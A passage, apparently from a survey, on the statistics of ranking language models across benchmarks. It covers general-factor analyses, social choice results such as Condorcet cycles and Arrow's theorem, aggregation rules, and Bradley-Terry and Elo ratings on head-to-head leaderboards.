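
Researchers summarise such correlations by looking for a few underlying dimensions. *Principal component analysis* finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most across models, then the next such sum that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. *Factor analysis* models each score as the sum of a part due to shared, unobserved factors and a remainder specific to the benchmark. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) prefers factor analysis for questions of validity, because a principal component includes the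 noise of individual benchmarks as well as what they share.

With either method, the first dimension accounts for most of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used factor analysis on 156 models and ten benchmarks and found a single factor that accounts for 75 per cent of the variance. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that the first component accounts for 90 per cent across 19 models and five benchmarks, and contrasts this with the 40 to 60 per cent typical of human test batteries. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), the figure is almost 70 per cent.

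The studies agree less on how many further dimensions there are. A common test, *parallel analysis*, keeps a dimension only if it is larger than those found in random data of the same shape. It kept one dimension in the study of 156 models and up to three in *Cost-Efficient Estimation*. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a second component was borderline. This component, named "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models, seemed to combine strength at agentic tasks with weakness at vision and perhaps mathematics. The number of dimensions also depends on the method. *One Capability or Many?* found that a standard criterion for comparing statistical models favoured four factors on nearly one-dimensional data, because it rewards adding factors even when they explain very little.

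The choice of tests also affects the answer. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts an early study that found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) with another that found only one. Factor analysis can reveal the structure of an ability only if the tests cover most of its relevant aspects, and psychologists needed decades to assemble such a collection for people. If today's benchmarks cover a narrow range of tasks, a single strong factor may partly reflect the choice of tasks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a correlation of only 0.04 between a code-writing benchmark and a hard general-knowledge benchmark, which hints at this problem, although the paper reported correlations based on as few as five models.

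A harder test is to predict results that were not used to build the ranking. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, collected 5,371 developer-reported scores on 148 benchmarks. They fitted one global ordering to part of the data and compared it with the rankings on benchmarks they had held back. The average rank correlation was about 0.84 in their stricter comparison and 0.80 in the broader one. This is good evidence that a single ordering helps predict performance on new tasks. But if scores follow a normal distribution, a rank correlation of 0.80 still means the two rankings disagree on the order of about one pair of models in five.

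### The size of the models

Large models tend to do better than small ones at almost everything, so a sample that contains both will show a strong common factor even if that factor reflects only model size. Kearns makes this objection to earlier factor studies in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a thesis on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of mostly open models. Factor methods developed for human tests don't include parameter count, because people don't have one. Kearns built a statistical model in which size influences capabilities and capabilities influence scores. This model fitted the data better by measures that penalise complexity, and the dominant factor disappeared.

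Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, studied more than 4,000 models from the same leaderboard and linked about 40 per cent of the variance in scores to size. They still found a general factor, whose relation to size was highly stable, but they also needed a separate factor for each benchmark. When they predicted answers withheld from the fitting, a single general factor ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 90 per cent of the time. Adding the benchmark-specific factors raised this to 95 per cent. Six unrelated factors, without a general one, also reached 95 per cent but fitted the correlations between items less well. Some of the benchmark-specific factors can move against the general trend, so that gains from scaling on one benchmark accompany losses on another.

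The objection limits what we can infer from the ordering about models of similar size, but it doesn't refute the ordering. If larger models really are better at nearly everything, they dominate smaller ones, whatever we call the factor. A wide range of release dates has the same effect as a wide range of sizes. Epoch AI warns that correlations will be higher among benchmarks whose results span many years, since models released years apart differ on almost any task.

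This effect can be strong. Suppose each score is a model's general level plus an independent deviation specific to the benchmark, both normally distributed, and the deviations have a standard deviation of 5 points. If the general level has a standard deviation of 20 points, the correlation between two benchmarks is 400/425, or 0.94, and they order 11 per cent of model pairs differently. Among models of similar size and age, whose general levels have a standard deviation of only 5 points, the correlation falls to 0.5 and the benchmarks order a third of pairs differently, even though the scores arise in the same way.

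### Why high correlations leave pairs unranked

A correlation is an average over all the models in a sample, and models that are far apart contribute most to it, whereas incomparability arises mainly between models that are close. The number of benchmarks also matters, because dominance requires agreement on all of them. If *p* benchmarks all correlate with one another at *r*, the first principal component accounts for a share (1 + (*p* − 1)*r*)/*p* of the variance. With five benchmarks and a share of 90 per cent, *r* is 0.875. For normally distributed scores, about a third of all pairs of models would then be incomparable.

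Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, looked for items on which some families of models do unexpectedly well or badly given their overall level. They then rescored five benchmarks using items that showed little of this effect, while keeping the mix of topics and difficulty. The rank correlations between the old and new rankings were high, from 0.900 to 0.948. But on four of the five benchmarks, between 30.9 and 47.1 per cent of the pairs of models from different families that had been within one point of each other changed places, which was 17 to 29 percentage points more than with comparable random selections of items. The fifth benchmark showed no reliable excess.

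*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, reports that one component accounts for 95.25 per cent of the variance in a table of accuracies by task and model. Yet two benchmarks that test how well models score the severity of software vulnerabilities ranked the same ten models very differently, with a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.29. Ignoring ties, they put 16 of the 45 pairs of models in opposite orders. The two benchmarks extract and mark answers by incompatible rules, so these reversals may come from the marking more than from the models.

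### Methods that keep the partial order

The simplest alternative to a ranking is the *Pareto set*, the list of models that no other model dominates. Among the five models in Anthropic's table, it consists of Fable 5.2 and Carbon. Grynets and colleagues compute such sets for engineers who must choose a model for one application. If price is added as a column, Opus 5.5 joins the set because it costs half as much as Fable 5.2, while Fable 5.1 and Astra cost more than Fable 5.2 and stay out. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) instead proposes a small portfolio of rankings for users with different preferences.

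Both options take the scores as given. If the tasks are a sample from a larger population, the aim is to find which models do better across that whole population. Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance*, do this without fixing a single scale. They consider every utility function (a way of assigning values to results) that is consistent with the comparisons the user is willing to make. One model ranks above another only if its average utility is at least as high under all of these functions.

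Suppose each task yields two scores, accuracy and robustness. On the first task, A gets (90, 80) and B gets (60, 50). On the second, A gets (70, 60) and B gets (90, 80). Each model scores higher on one task, so neither dominates task by task. But both get (90, 80) once, and A's other result is higher than B's on both scores. A's average utility is therefore higher under any utility function that increases with both scores. The method ranks the pair by ignoring which task produced which result. That is reasonable if the tasks are interchangeable draws from a population, but not if the first is arithmetic and the second is medical diagnosis.

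The user can also supply partial information about intervals. Suppose A scores 80 on both of two tasks and B scores 60 and 90. Order alone cannot rank them, because a user might value the step from 80 to 90 more than the step from 60 to 80. If the user can say that the lower step is worth at least as much as the upper one, this rules out some utility functions and A ranks above B. Without such information or a threshold for the smallest difference in utility that counts, the method essentially reduces to first-order stochastic dominance, a classical way to compare distributions. The method therefore covers cases between bare order and a full interval scale, and users need to assume only as much structure as they can justify.

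*Depth functions* describe how the partial order varies from task to task. For ordinary numbers, the median is deepest and extreme values are shallow. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (Rodemann and Blocher, 2024) applies a version for partial orders, the *union-free generic depth*, to algorithms that train neural networks. A partial order lies between a set of observed orders if it contains every comparison they all share and no comparison that appears in none of them. For example, if one task puts A above both B and C, and another puts A and C above B, then the ranking A, C, B lies between the two orders. So does the order whose only comparison is A above B. A partial order's depth is a weighted share of the suitable small sets of observed orders that it lies between.

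*Towards Better Open-Ended Text Generation* (2024) uses this depth to compare decoding methods, the rules by which a language model picks its next word. Each of 1,314 prompts gives one partial order of the methods, and the depths identify the most typical and most unusual orders. As the survey *Machine Learning and Data Analysis Using Posets* (2024) points out, the method treats each order as a whole instead of breaking it into pairs. A typical order can therefore include incomparable methods.

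This approach needs enough data to show which partial orders are common. Four models can form 219 different partial orders, compared with 24 rankings without ties, so 1,314 prompts can be enough. Ten models can form more than six trillion partial orders, and a benchmark of ordinary size might never produce the same one twice.

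## Combining many tasks into one ranking: Arrow's theorem

Partial orders leave some pairs of models unranked, but a leaderboard must rank every model, so its builder has to decide how to combine results on many tasks into a single ranking. *Social choice theory*, the study of collective decisions, has addressed the same problem for voters and candidates since the eighteenth century. Its results apply to leaderboards if we treat each task as a voter and each model as a candidate. A task is a benchmark, or part of one, that gives every model a score, and the task's ballot is the ranking of the models by that score.

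### Condorcet's paradox

The simplest rule is *pairwise majority*: A ranks above B if A beats B on more tasks than B beats A. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed that this can fail with only three voters and three candidates:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | A | B | C |
| Task 2 | B | C | A |
| Task 3 | C | A | B |

A beats B on tasks 1 and 3, B beats C on tasks 1 and 2, and C beats A on tasks 2 and 3. Each task gives a proper ranking, but the majority relation forms a *Condorcet cycle*. Because the relation isn't transitive, no assignment of numbers can represent it.

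Real tables don't have to contain a cycle. In Anthropic's table of five models and seven benchmarks, pairwise majority ranks the models Fable 5.2, Carbon, Opus 5.5, Astra and Fable 5.1, from best to worst, and the average percentage gives the same order. But Carbon beats both Opus and Astra, and Opus beats Astra, by only four benchmarks to three each. If Astra had scored 1.6 points higher on Chartography, it would have beaten Carbon, and those three models would have formed a cycle.

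### Arrow's conditions

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, restate his theorem for *ordinal* benchmarks, which use only the ranking of the models on each task. In benchmark terms, Arrow's conditions are:

- *Universal domain*: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of task rankings.
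- *Social ordering*: the result is always a weak order.
- *Weak Pareto*: if A beats B on every task, A ranks above B.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the order of A and B depends only on which of them is ahead on each task, and not on how any other model does.
- *Non-dictatorship*: no single task settles every comparison regardless of the others.

With at least three models and two tasks, no rule satisfies all five conditions. Arrow kept the set of candidates fixed and let the rankings vary. On leaderboards, independence usually fails in a slightly different way, when adding a new model reverses the order of two existing ones.

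### Why the conditions conflict

The proof shows that any rule satisfying the first four conditions has a dictator. Suppose that for one pair of models, A and B, the overall ranking puts A above B whenever every task in some set *G* does and every other task puts B above A. Now let every task in *G* rank A above B and B above C, and let every other task put B above both A and C. The overall ranking puts A above B by assumption, and B above C because every task does. By transitivity, it puts A above C. This holds however the tasks outside *G* order A and C, so by independence the overall ranking puts A above C whenever every task in *G* does. Similar steps extend this result to every pair of models, and a set with this property is called *decisive*.

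Next, take a decisive set with at least two tasks and split it in two. Suppose the first part ranks the models A, B, C, the second part C, A, B, and all remaining tasks B, C, A, which is Condorcet's pattern again. The combined ranking puts A above B, because both parts of the decisive set do. If it also puts A above C, it matches the first part on that pair against all the other tasks. If it doesn't, C is at least level with A and therefore above B, so the combined ranking matches the second part on C and B against all the others. In both cases, the part it matches is decisive by the previous step.

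Weak Pareto makes the set of all tasks decisive. Repeatedly splitting that set leaves a single decisive task, which is a dictator.

### How far irrelevant changes move a leaderboard

Many ordinal leaderboards give up independence. HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a set of evaluations from Stanford, has ranked models by *mean win rate*, the share of all comparisons with other models, over all tasks, that a model wins. Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tasks:

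| Number of tasks | Ranking of three models | Ranking after D joins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

Before D joins, A and B have 10 wins each and C has 7. D loses to B on all nine tasks but to A on only six, so B now has 19 wins and A has 16. (The paper gives A 17, an error that doesn't change the ranking.) B now ranks first alone, although the order of A, B and C on each task hasn't changed.

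The size of such effects doesn't follow from Arrow's theorem, so Zhang and Hardt measured them on eleven ordinal benchmarks and seven *cardinal* ones, which average scores. Their measure of *diversity* runs from 0, when all tasks rank the models identically, to 1, when the rankings are as unrelated as random ones. *Sensitivity* is the largest rearrangement they could produce with changes that ought not to matter. For ordinal benchmarks, they searched for weaker models whose addition would most change the order of the top fifth. For cardinal benchmarks, they calculated the effect of replacing part of a task's answer key with random answers. This pulls every score on the task towards the level of guessing, which narrows the gaps between models but preserves their order.

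More diverse benchmarks were more sensitive. Among cardinal benchmarks, diversity had a correlation of 0.96 with sensitivity when sensitivity was measured as the share of model pairs that changed order, and 0.77 when it was measured as the largest move by any one model. For ordinal benchmarks, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.50. The Open LLM Leaderboard had a diversity of 0.82, and the worst changes reversed 54 per cent of its pairs. GLUE, an older and more uniform set of language tasks, had a diversity of 0.16, and the worst changes reversed 11 per cent.

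Some such relation has to hold, since no reweighting can reorder models that every task ranks identically. The fitted trend also includes two artificial benchmarks, one constant and one random, which sit at the extremes. The cardinal figures are worst cases in which 99 per cent or more of a task's answers could be randomised, cutting the task's weight in the average to a hundredth or less. But even when every task on the Open LLM Leaderboard kept at least half of its answers, so that no task's weight fell by more than half, the worst case reversed 13 per cent of pairs and moved one model across 45 per cent of the ranking. The researchers have since turned the two measures into BenchBench, a maintained benchmark of benchmarks.

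### When the voters are metrics

Instead of tasks, the voters can be the different metrics that a benchmark records for the same task. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, studied HELM's results on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and found this cycle in the subject Formal Logic:

| Metric | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 (0.65) | Qwen1.5 (0.49) | GPT-3.5 (0.40) |
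| Time in seconds | Qwen1.5 (0.32) | GPT-3.5 (0.41) | GPT-4 (0.49) |
| Answer length in bytes | GPT-3.5 (1.00) | GPT-4 (1.17) | Qwen1.5 (2.00) |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. This cycle doesn't make ability at formal logic intransitive, because two of the three criteria are speed and brevity.

The researchers found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. They searched every triple of models with complete data under every triple drawn from six metrics, so this result shows that almost every subject contains a cycle, but not that cycles are common. They also ranked the 15 most accurate models in each subject by average position on accuracy, time and length. In 44 subjects, adding one model changed the order of some pair among the 15. In High School World History, for example, adding Llama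 2 moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth. Llama 2 was less accurate than all 15 models, but it was faster than Claude 3 Opus.

A second experiment gives an actual rate. Gordienko and colleagues combined 83 selections of models with 42 selections of metrics and all 57 subjects, which makes 198,702 cases. Pairwise majority was transitive in 93.65 per cent of them, compared with 66.64 per cent for random rankings of the same sizes. The difference depends heavily on the number of models. With three metrics, the percentages of transitive cases were:

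| Models | HELM MMLU | Random rankings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98.3 | 94.4 |
| 5 | 94.0 | 67.6 |
| 9 | 80.0 | 14.2 |

Three random rankings of three models form a cycle in only 12 of 216 combinations, so a transitive result for three models is weak evidence of structure. The result for nine models is much stronger evidence, though it comes from a single selection of models.

The choice of metrics matters at least as much. Four of the six metrics in this experiment are versions of accuracy that differ only in how strictly an answer must match the expected text. With three accuracy metrics, majority voting gave a transitive ranking in every case. With two accuracy metrics and one of time or length, the ranking was transitive in 99.94 per cent of cases, but the two accuracy metrics nearly always agree and so decide the majority, which makes the result mostly an accuracy ranking. With one accuracy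 metric plus time and length, the ranking was transitive in 80.84 per cent of cases. On OpenML, a collection of 80 datasets, majority voting on accuracy, training time and test time gave a transitive ranking of seven older learning algorithms for only 40 datasets.

### Patterns of rankings that prevent cycles

Arrow's proof needs the freedom to choose any combination of rankings. If the data never contain some combinations, pairwise majority may satisfy all the remaining conditions. The best-known case is a *single-peaked* set of rankings, which the economist Duncan Black described in 1948. Rankings are single-peaked if the candidates can be arranged on a line so that each voter has a favourite and likes the others less the further they lie from it in either direction. For example, if models are ordered by size, the ranking by speed might peak at the small end and the ranking by accuracy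 at a larger model.

MMLU's Human Aging questions provide an example. Of three models, GPT-4-1106 is the most accurate, GPT-3.5 is the fastest, and GPT-4-0613 gives the shortest answers. GPT-4-0613 comes second on both accuracy and speed, so the rankings are single-peaked when it is in the middle of the line, and it beats each of the other models on two of the three metrics.

We can see why cycles cannot arise by taking an odd number of voters and ordering them by the position of their favourites. The median voter's favourite beats every candidate to its right, because the median voter and everyone whose favourite is at the same point or further left prefer it, and they are a majority. The same argument applies to candidates on its left, so it beats all the others. If we remove it, the remaining rankings are still single-peaked, so another candidate beats all those left, and so on down the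 list. Morreau (2025), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, observes that Condorcet's example cannot be single-peaked on any line. The middle of three candidates would never be a voter's last choice, but in Condorcet's example every candidate comes last once.

Gordienko and colleagues also tested two other patterns. Rankings are *group-separable* if every set of three or more models can be split into two groups so that each metric ranks one group entirely above the other, though metrics may differ about which group is higher. This also prevents cycles when the number of metrics is odd. Rankings are *distance-restricted to degree 1* if any two metrics disagree about at most one pair of models. When all the metrics were accuracy metrics, 99.0 per cent of the combinations of models and metrics were single-peaked in all 57 subjects, 88.0 per cent were group-separable and 79.3 per cent were distance-restricted.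 When the metrics included time or length, the figures dropped to 33.1, 27.5 and 4.3 per cent. We should expect this much structure among the accuracy metrics, because they are four ways of marking the same answers. It doesn't show whether different subjects or benchmarks agree.

Correlations between capability benchmarks show that they mostly agree, so universal domain describes them poorly too. The agreement is weaker when the voters are single tasks instead of whole benchmarks. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compares 16 systems on agentic benchmarks and finds that one component explains 67.1 per cent of the variance across benchmarks but only 32.0 per cent across single tasks, where chance also plays a larger part. General agreement makes cycles rarer but doesn't rule them out. A difference of a point or two can create one among models as close as Carbon, Opus 5.5 and Astra.

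### Whether scores escape the theorem

Arrow's theorem covers rules that use only rankings, but most benchmarks also have scores, which can be averaged. The arithmetic mean always gives a weak order, respects unanimity and has no dictator, and the order of two models depends only on their own scores. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) tested this last property by adding systems one at a time to the GLUE leaderboard and counting how often a new system changed the order of the existing ones. This never happened under the mean, but it happened about eight times per run under a rule that awards points for rank.

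According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the economist Amartya Sen concluded from Arrow's theorem that rankings contain too little information for good collective choices. Fleurbaey's *On the informational basis of social choice* describes a consensus that the missing information is comparisons between people, such as whether one voter's gain outweighs another's loss. For benchmarks, the missing information is how many points on one are worth a point on another. A plain mean assumes that a point is worth the same on every benchmark.

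Meaningful intervals within each benchmark cannot replace that rate. Suppose every benchmark is an interval scale, like temperature in Celsius, whose unit and zero point we can choose separately. If model A scores 80 and model B scores 70 on one benchmark, a new unit and zero can turn these scores into 51 and 50, or 99 and 1, or any other two numbers with A ahead. If the overall order of A and B must stay the same under all such changes and depend only on their own scores, it can depend only on which model is ahead on each benchmark. Rankings contain this same information, so Arrow's theorem applies again.

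Averaging benchmarks therefore assumes how many points on one are worth a point on another. Doubling all the scores on one benchmark has the same effect on the ranking as doubling its weight, and randomising half of its answer key has the same effect as halving its weight. Zhang and Hardt also object that a mean rewards progress on easy tasks more than on hard ones when points on the easy tasks take less effort to gain. A point may not even be worth the same amount throughout a single benchmark, if scores flatten out near the top as they do on the S-shaped curve in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

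Benchmark builders sometimes divide each benchmark's scores by the range among the models tested, so that all benchmarks have the same spread. This makes the ranking of two models depend on irrelevant models again. Suppose A scores 80 and 50 on two benchmarks and B scores 70 and 65. If a third model scores 60 and 40, the ranges are 20 and 25. A leads by half a range on the first benchmark and trails by 0.6 of a range on the second, so B wins. If the third model scores 70 and 0 instead, the ranges are 10 and 65. A now leads by a full range and trails by less than a quarter of one, so A wins.

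### Independent units and the geometric mean

Scores may also have a fixed zero but a free choice of unit, as lengths and running times do. The mathematicians János Aczél and Fred Roberts proved that if each benchmark's unit can change independently, then under mild conditions the only suitable way of combining the scores is a weighted geometric mean:

*M* = *x*<sub>1</sub><sup>*w*<sub>1</sub></sup> × *x*<sub>2</sub><sup>*w*<sub>2</sub></sup> × … × *x*<sub>*n*</sub><sup>*w*<sub>*n*</sub></sup>

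where *x*<sub>*i*</sub> is the score on benchmark *i* and *w*<sub>*i*</sub> its weight. Multiplying all scores on benchmark *i* by a constant *k* multiplies every model's *M* by *k*<sup>*w*<sub>*i*</sub></sup>, which leaves the order and the ratios between models unchanged.

Computer engineers reached the same recommendation from practice. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, argued against taking the arithmetic mean of running times that have been divided by a reference machine's times. Suppose machine X runs two programs in 2 and 40 seconds, and machine Y runs them in 8 and 10. Y takes 4 times as long as X on the first program and 0.25 times as long on the second, an average of 2.125. If Y is the reference instead, X also averages 2.125. Whichever machine is the reference, the other appears to take more than twice as long. The geometric mean of the ratios is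 1 in both cases.

But the geometric mean doesn't reflect total running time, which a user may care about. Y finishes both programs in a total of 18 seconds, while X needs 42. Seconds are comparable across programs, so someone who will run each program once should add the times.

The difficulty with AI scores is choosing the zero, since an accuracy of zero is a natural zero for correct answers and an accuracy of 100 per cent is just as natural a zero for errors. Suppose A scores 99 and 50 per cent on two benchmarks and B scores 96 and 55. B is ahead on the geometric mean of the accuracies, with about 72.7 to A's 70.4, but A is ahead on the geometric mean of the error rates, with about 7.1 to B's 13.4. The arithmetic mean favours B either way, but it assumes that a point on one benchmark is worth a point on the other.

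### What each rule gives up

| Rule | How it ranks models | What it gives up or assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise majority | By who wins more tasks, pair by pair | Can produce cycles |
| Borda count | By points for rank on each task, from 0 for last place upwards | Another model can reverse a pair |
| Mean win rate | By the share of comparisons won | Another model can reverse a pair |
| Kemeny ranking | By the order that contradicts the fewest pairwise results on the tasks | Another model can reverse a pair, and large cases are very hard to compute |
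| Arithmetic mean | By average score | Assumes an exchange rate between benchmarks |
| Geometric mean | By the product of scores, with weights as powers | Assumes a meaningful zero on every benchmark |

Dominance, by contrast, gives up completeness. If no task has ties, the Borda count and mean win rate always produce the same ranking. Under both, a model can miss first place even if it beats every other model on a majority of tasks. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points out that this can happen under any rule that scores by rank. Suppose three tasks rank the models A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C on three of the five tasks, but B gets 7 Borda points and A gets 6.

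The Kemeny ranking always puts such a majority winner first, according to *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (2024). If the majority relation is a ranking without ties, the Kemeny ranking is identical to it. If the majorities form a cycle, the Kemeny ranking contradicts some of them. In Zhang and Hardt's nine-task example, A beats B by 6 to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4. The order A, B, C contradicts 10 of the 27 results, fewer than any other order. A therefore ranks above C, but C would rank above A if B were removed.

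This dependence on other models is a serious defect in a measurement. Adding a third rod to a comparison doesn't change which of the first two is longer. A mean win rate describes a model's standing in a particular collection of models, so it isn't a property of the model alone.

The same dependence can make a leaderboard harder to rig. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many tasks a developer would have to train a model on before it led the whole leaderboard, assuming that training on a task puts the model first on that task. On a set of 24 reasoning tasks with 4,507 models, the median was 22 tasks under mean win rate, 13 under the arithmetic mean and 12 under pairwise majority. A model that comes first on half the tasks cannot lose to any rival by majority, however badly it does on the other half. Under mean win rate, those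 bad results still count against it, because every model that beats it on a task gains a win.

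## Head-to-head comparisons, transitivity and cycles

Many leaderboards have no task scores to combine. On Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), people vote between two anonymous answers to the same prompt. Other leaderboards have a language model judge the two answers. The raw data are *win rates*, which record how often one model's answer beats another's. Unlike counts of correct answers, win rates can be intransitive, so observations can refute the claim that they are transitive.

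### Four kinds of transitivity

Transitivity needs restating for win rates, because A may usually beat B without always beating it. Leave ties aside for now, and suppose that A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time. *Stochastic transitivity* is a family of conditions on what must then hold between A and C:

- *Weak*: A beats C at least half the time.
- *Moderate*: A beats C at least as often as the smaller of the other two win rates.
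- *Strong*: A beats C at least as often as the larger of the other two win rates.
- *Linear*: each model has a score, and every win rate is *F*(*s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub>), where *F* is a single increasing function for all pairs.

Each condition implies the ones above it, and the converse fails in every case:

| A beats B | B beats C | A beats C | Strictest condition met |
|---|---|---|---|
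| .7 | .7 | .4 | None |
| .7 | .7 | .6 | Weak |
| .8 | .6 | .7 | Moderate |
| .7 | .7 | .7 | Strong |
| .7 | .7 | .75 | Linear |

The fourth row fails the linear condition because the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps, so an increasing function must give A a higher win rate against C than against B.

Under the weak condition, "wins at least half the time against" is a weak order, so a ranking can represent it. Under strong transitivity, the order also doesn't depend on the choice of opponent. If A beats B at least half the time, then A does at least as well as B against any third model. Under the linear condition, a larger gap between scores always means a higher win rate, so the sizes of the gaps are meaningful too.

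### The Bradley-Terry model and Elo ratings

The linear condition leaves the function *F* open. The *Bradley-Terry model* uses the logistic curve, the same form that the Rasch model uses for test items, so the log-odds of a win equal the difference between two scores:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub>,

where *p* is the probability that A beats B. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo introduced the formula in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, according to Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*. In the table's second row, a win rate of .7 has log-odds of about 0.85. A's score should then exceed C's by about 1.69, which predicts a win rate of about .84. The observed .6 leaves the order intact but is far from that prediction.

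*Elo ratings*, familiar from chess, put the same scores on a different scale:

*p* = 1/(1 + 10<sup>(*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>).

On Arena's scale, a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1 in the leader's favour. In late November, Gemini 4 Carbon led Claude Fable 5.2 by 25 points on the general board, which gives it an expected 53.6 per cent of the votes between them. Fable 5.2 led by 53 points on the web-page board, for an expected share of about 58 per cent.

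Adding 100 points to every rating changes none of these predictions, so a model rated 1,500 isn't 1.5 times as good as one rated 1,000. Differences between ratings are meaningful if the Bradley-Terry model holds, because they give the log-odds that one model beats another in a vote by these voters on these prompts.

Voters can also declare ties, which the Bradley-Terry model leaves out. One common fix counts a tie as half a win for each side. Another assumes that voters declare a tie whenever the gap in quality falls below some threshold, much as Luce assumed that listeners cannot tell two tones apart when the difference is too small. Ameli and colleagues found that standard statistical models with one tie setting for all pairs mispredicted the number of ties on Chatbot Arena by more than 10 per cent. Letting the setting vary from pair to pair cut the error by two orders of magnitude. Two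 pairs of AI models with the same gap in score can therefore tie at different rates.

### When Bradley-Terry scores exist

Bradley-Terry scores exist exactly when the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle of comparisons. Xing (2026) states this result in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* for any set of models linked by comparisons, provided no win rate is 0 or 1. The scores are then unique up to an added constant.

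If scores exist, the log-odds around the cycle from A to B to C and back to A sum to (*s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub>) + (*s*<sub>B</sub> − *s*<sub>C</sub>) + (*s*<sub>C</sub> − *s*<sub>A</sub>), which is zero. Conversely, if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle, we can construct scores by giving one model a score of 0 and every other model the sum of the log-odds along some chain of comparisons from it to the first. Any two chains from the same model give the same score, because following one chain and returning along the other forms a cycle, and the sum around that cycle is zero. Once we have chosen the first model's score, the comparisons determine all the rest, so the scores are fixed except for an added constant.

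Here is a case that fails the condition. Three types of prompt are equally common, the numbers give the quality of each model's answers, and the better answer always wins:

| Prompt type | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

In the rankings from Condorcet's paradox, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two times in three. The odds of each win are 2 to 1, so the log-odds are ln 2. Around the cycle, the log-odds sum to 3 ln 2, or about 2.08. Bradley-Terry scores would require a sum of zero, so no such scores fit these probabilities.

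The condition can also fail when the majorities form no cycle. Suppose that type 1 makes up 60 per cent of the prompts and the other two types 20 per cent each. Then A beats B 80 per cent of the time, B beats C 80 per cent of the time, and A beats C 60 per cent of the time. The ranking is A, B, C, but the log-odds of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A still sum to about 2.4 rather than zero. The Bradley-Terry model would predict from the first two win rates that A beats C 94 per cent of the time.

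### Fitting scores that do not exist

A leaderboard can still fit Bradley-Terry scores when the condition fails. The usual method, maximum likelihood, finds the scores at which each model's expected number of wins equals its actual number. In the case with equally common prompt types, if all pairs meet equally often, each model wins half its comparisons. The fit therefore gives all three models the same score and predicts a 50 per cent win rate in every pairing, although the true rates in each pairing are 67 and 33 per cent.

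Even this tie depends on how often each pair is compared. If the same voters compare the same models, but compare A with B ten times as often as either of the other pairs, the fit ranks A first, C second and B last. It predicts that C beats B about 57 per cent of the time, although B wins two thirds of their comparisons.

A Bradley-Terry fit can also reverse the order of two models even when most voters prefer the better model in every pair. In an example from Xing, A is better than B and B is better than C, but voters notice some differences more easily than others. For instance, A might beat both B and C 60 per cent of the time, while B beats C 88 per cent of the time. Over 100 comparisons of each pair, A wins 120 and B wins 128. B gets the higher score because Bradley-Terry scores rank models by total wins when every pair is compared equally often. Mean win rate can reverse the order in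 the same way.

### Models, judges and pooling

Intransitive results have three possible sources, which call for different remedies. The first is the competitors themselves, as in rock-paper-scissors, where no judge is involved and each strategy's success depends on the opponent's. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier studies of such games. Balduzzi and colleagues (2019) separated the transitive part of the results from the cyclic part. Czarnecki and colleagues (2020) found that cycles are more common among players of medium strength than among the weakest or strongest. AI models that negotiate or play against each other could produce cycles in this way. On Arena, models answer separately, so one model's answer doesn't affect the other's.

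A judge can produce a cycle even on a single prompt with three fixed answers. Suppose a judge prefers the shorter of two answers unless the longer one is much more accurate. Answer A is short and rough, C is long and accurate, and B is in between on both. The judge prefers A to B and B to C because the preferred answer is shorter, but prefers C to A because C is much more accurate.

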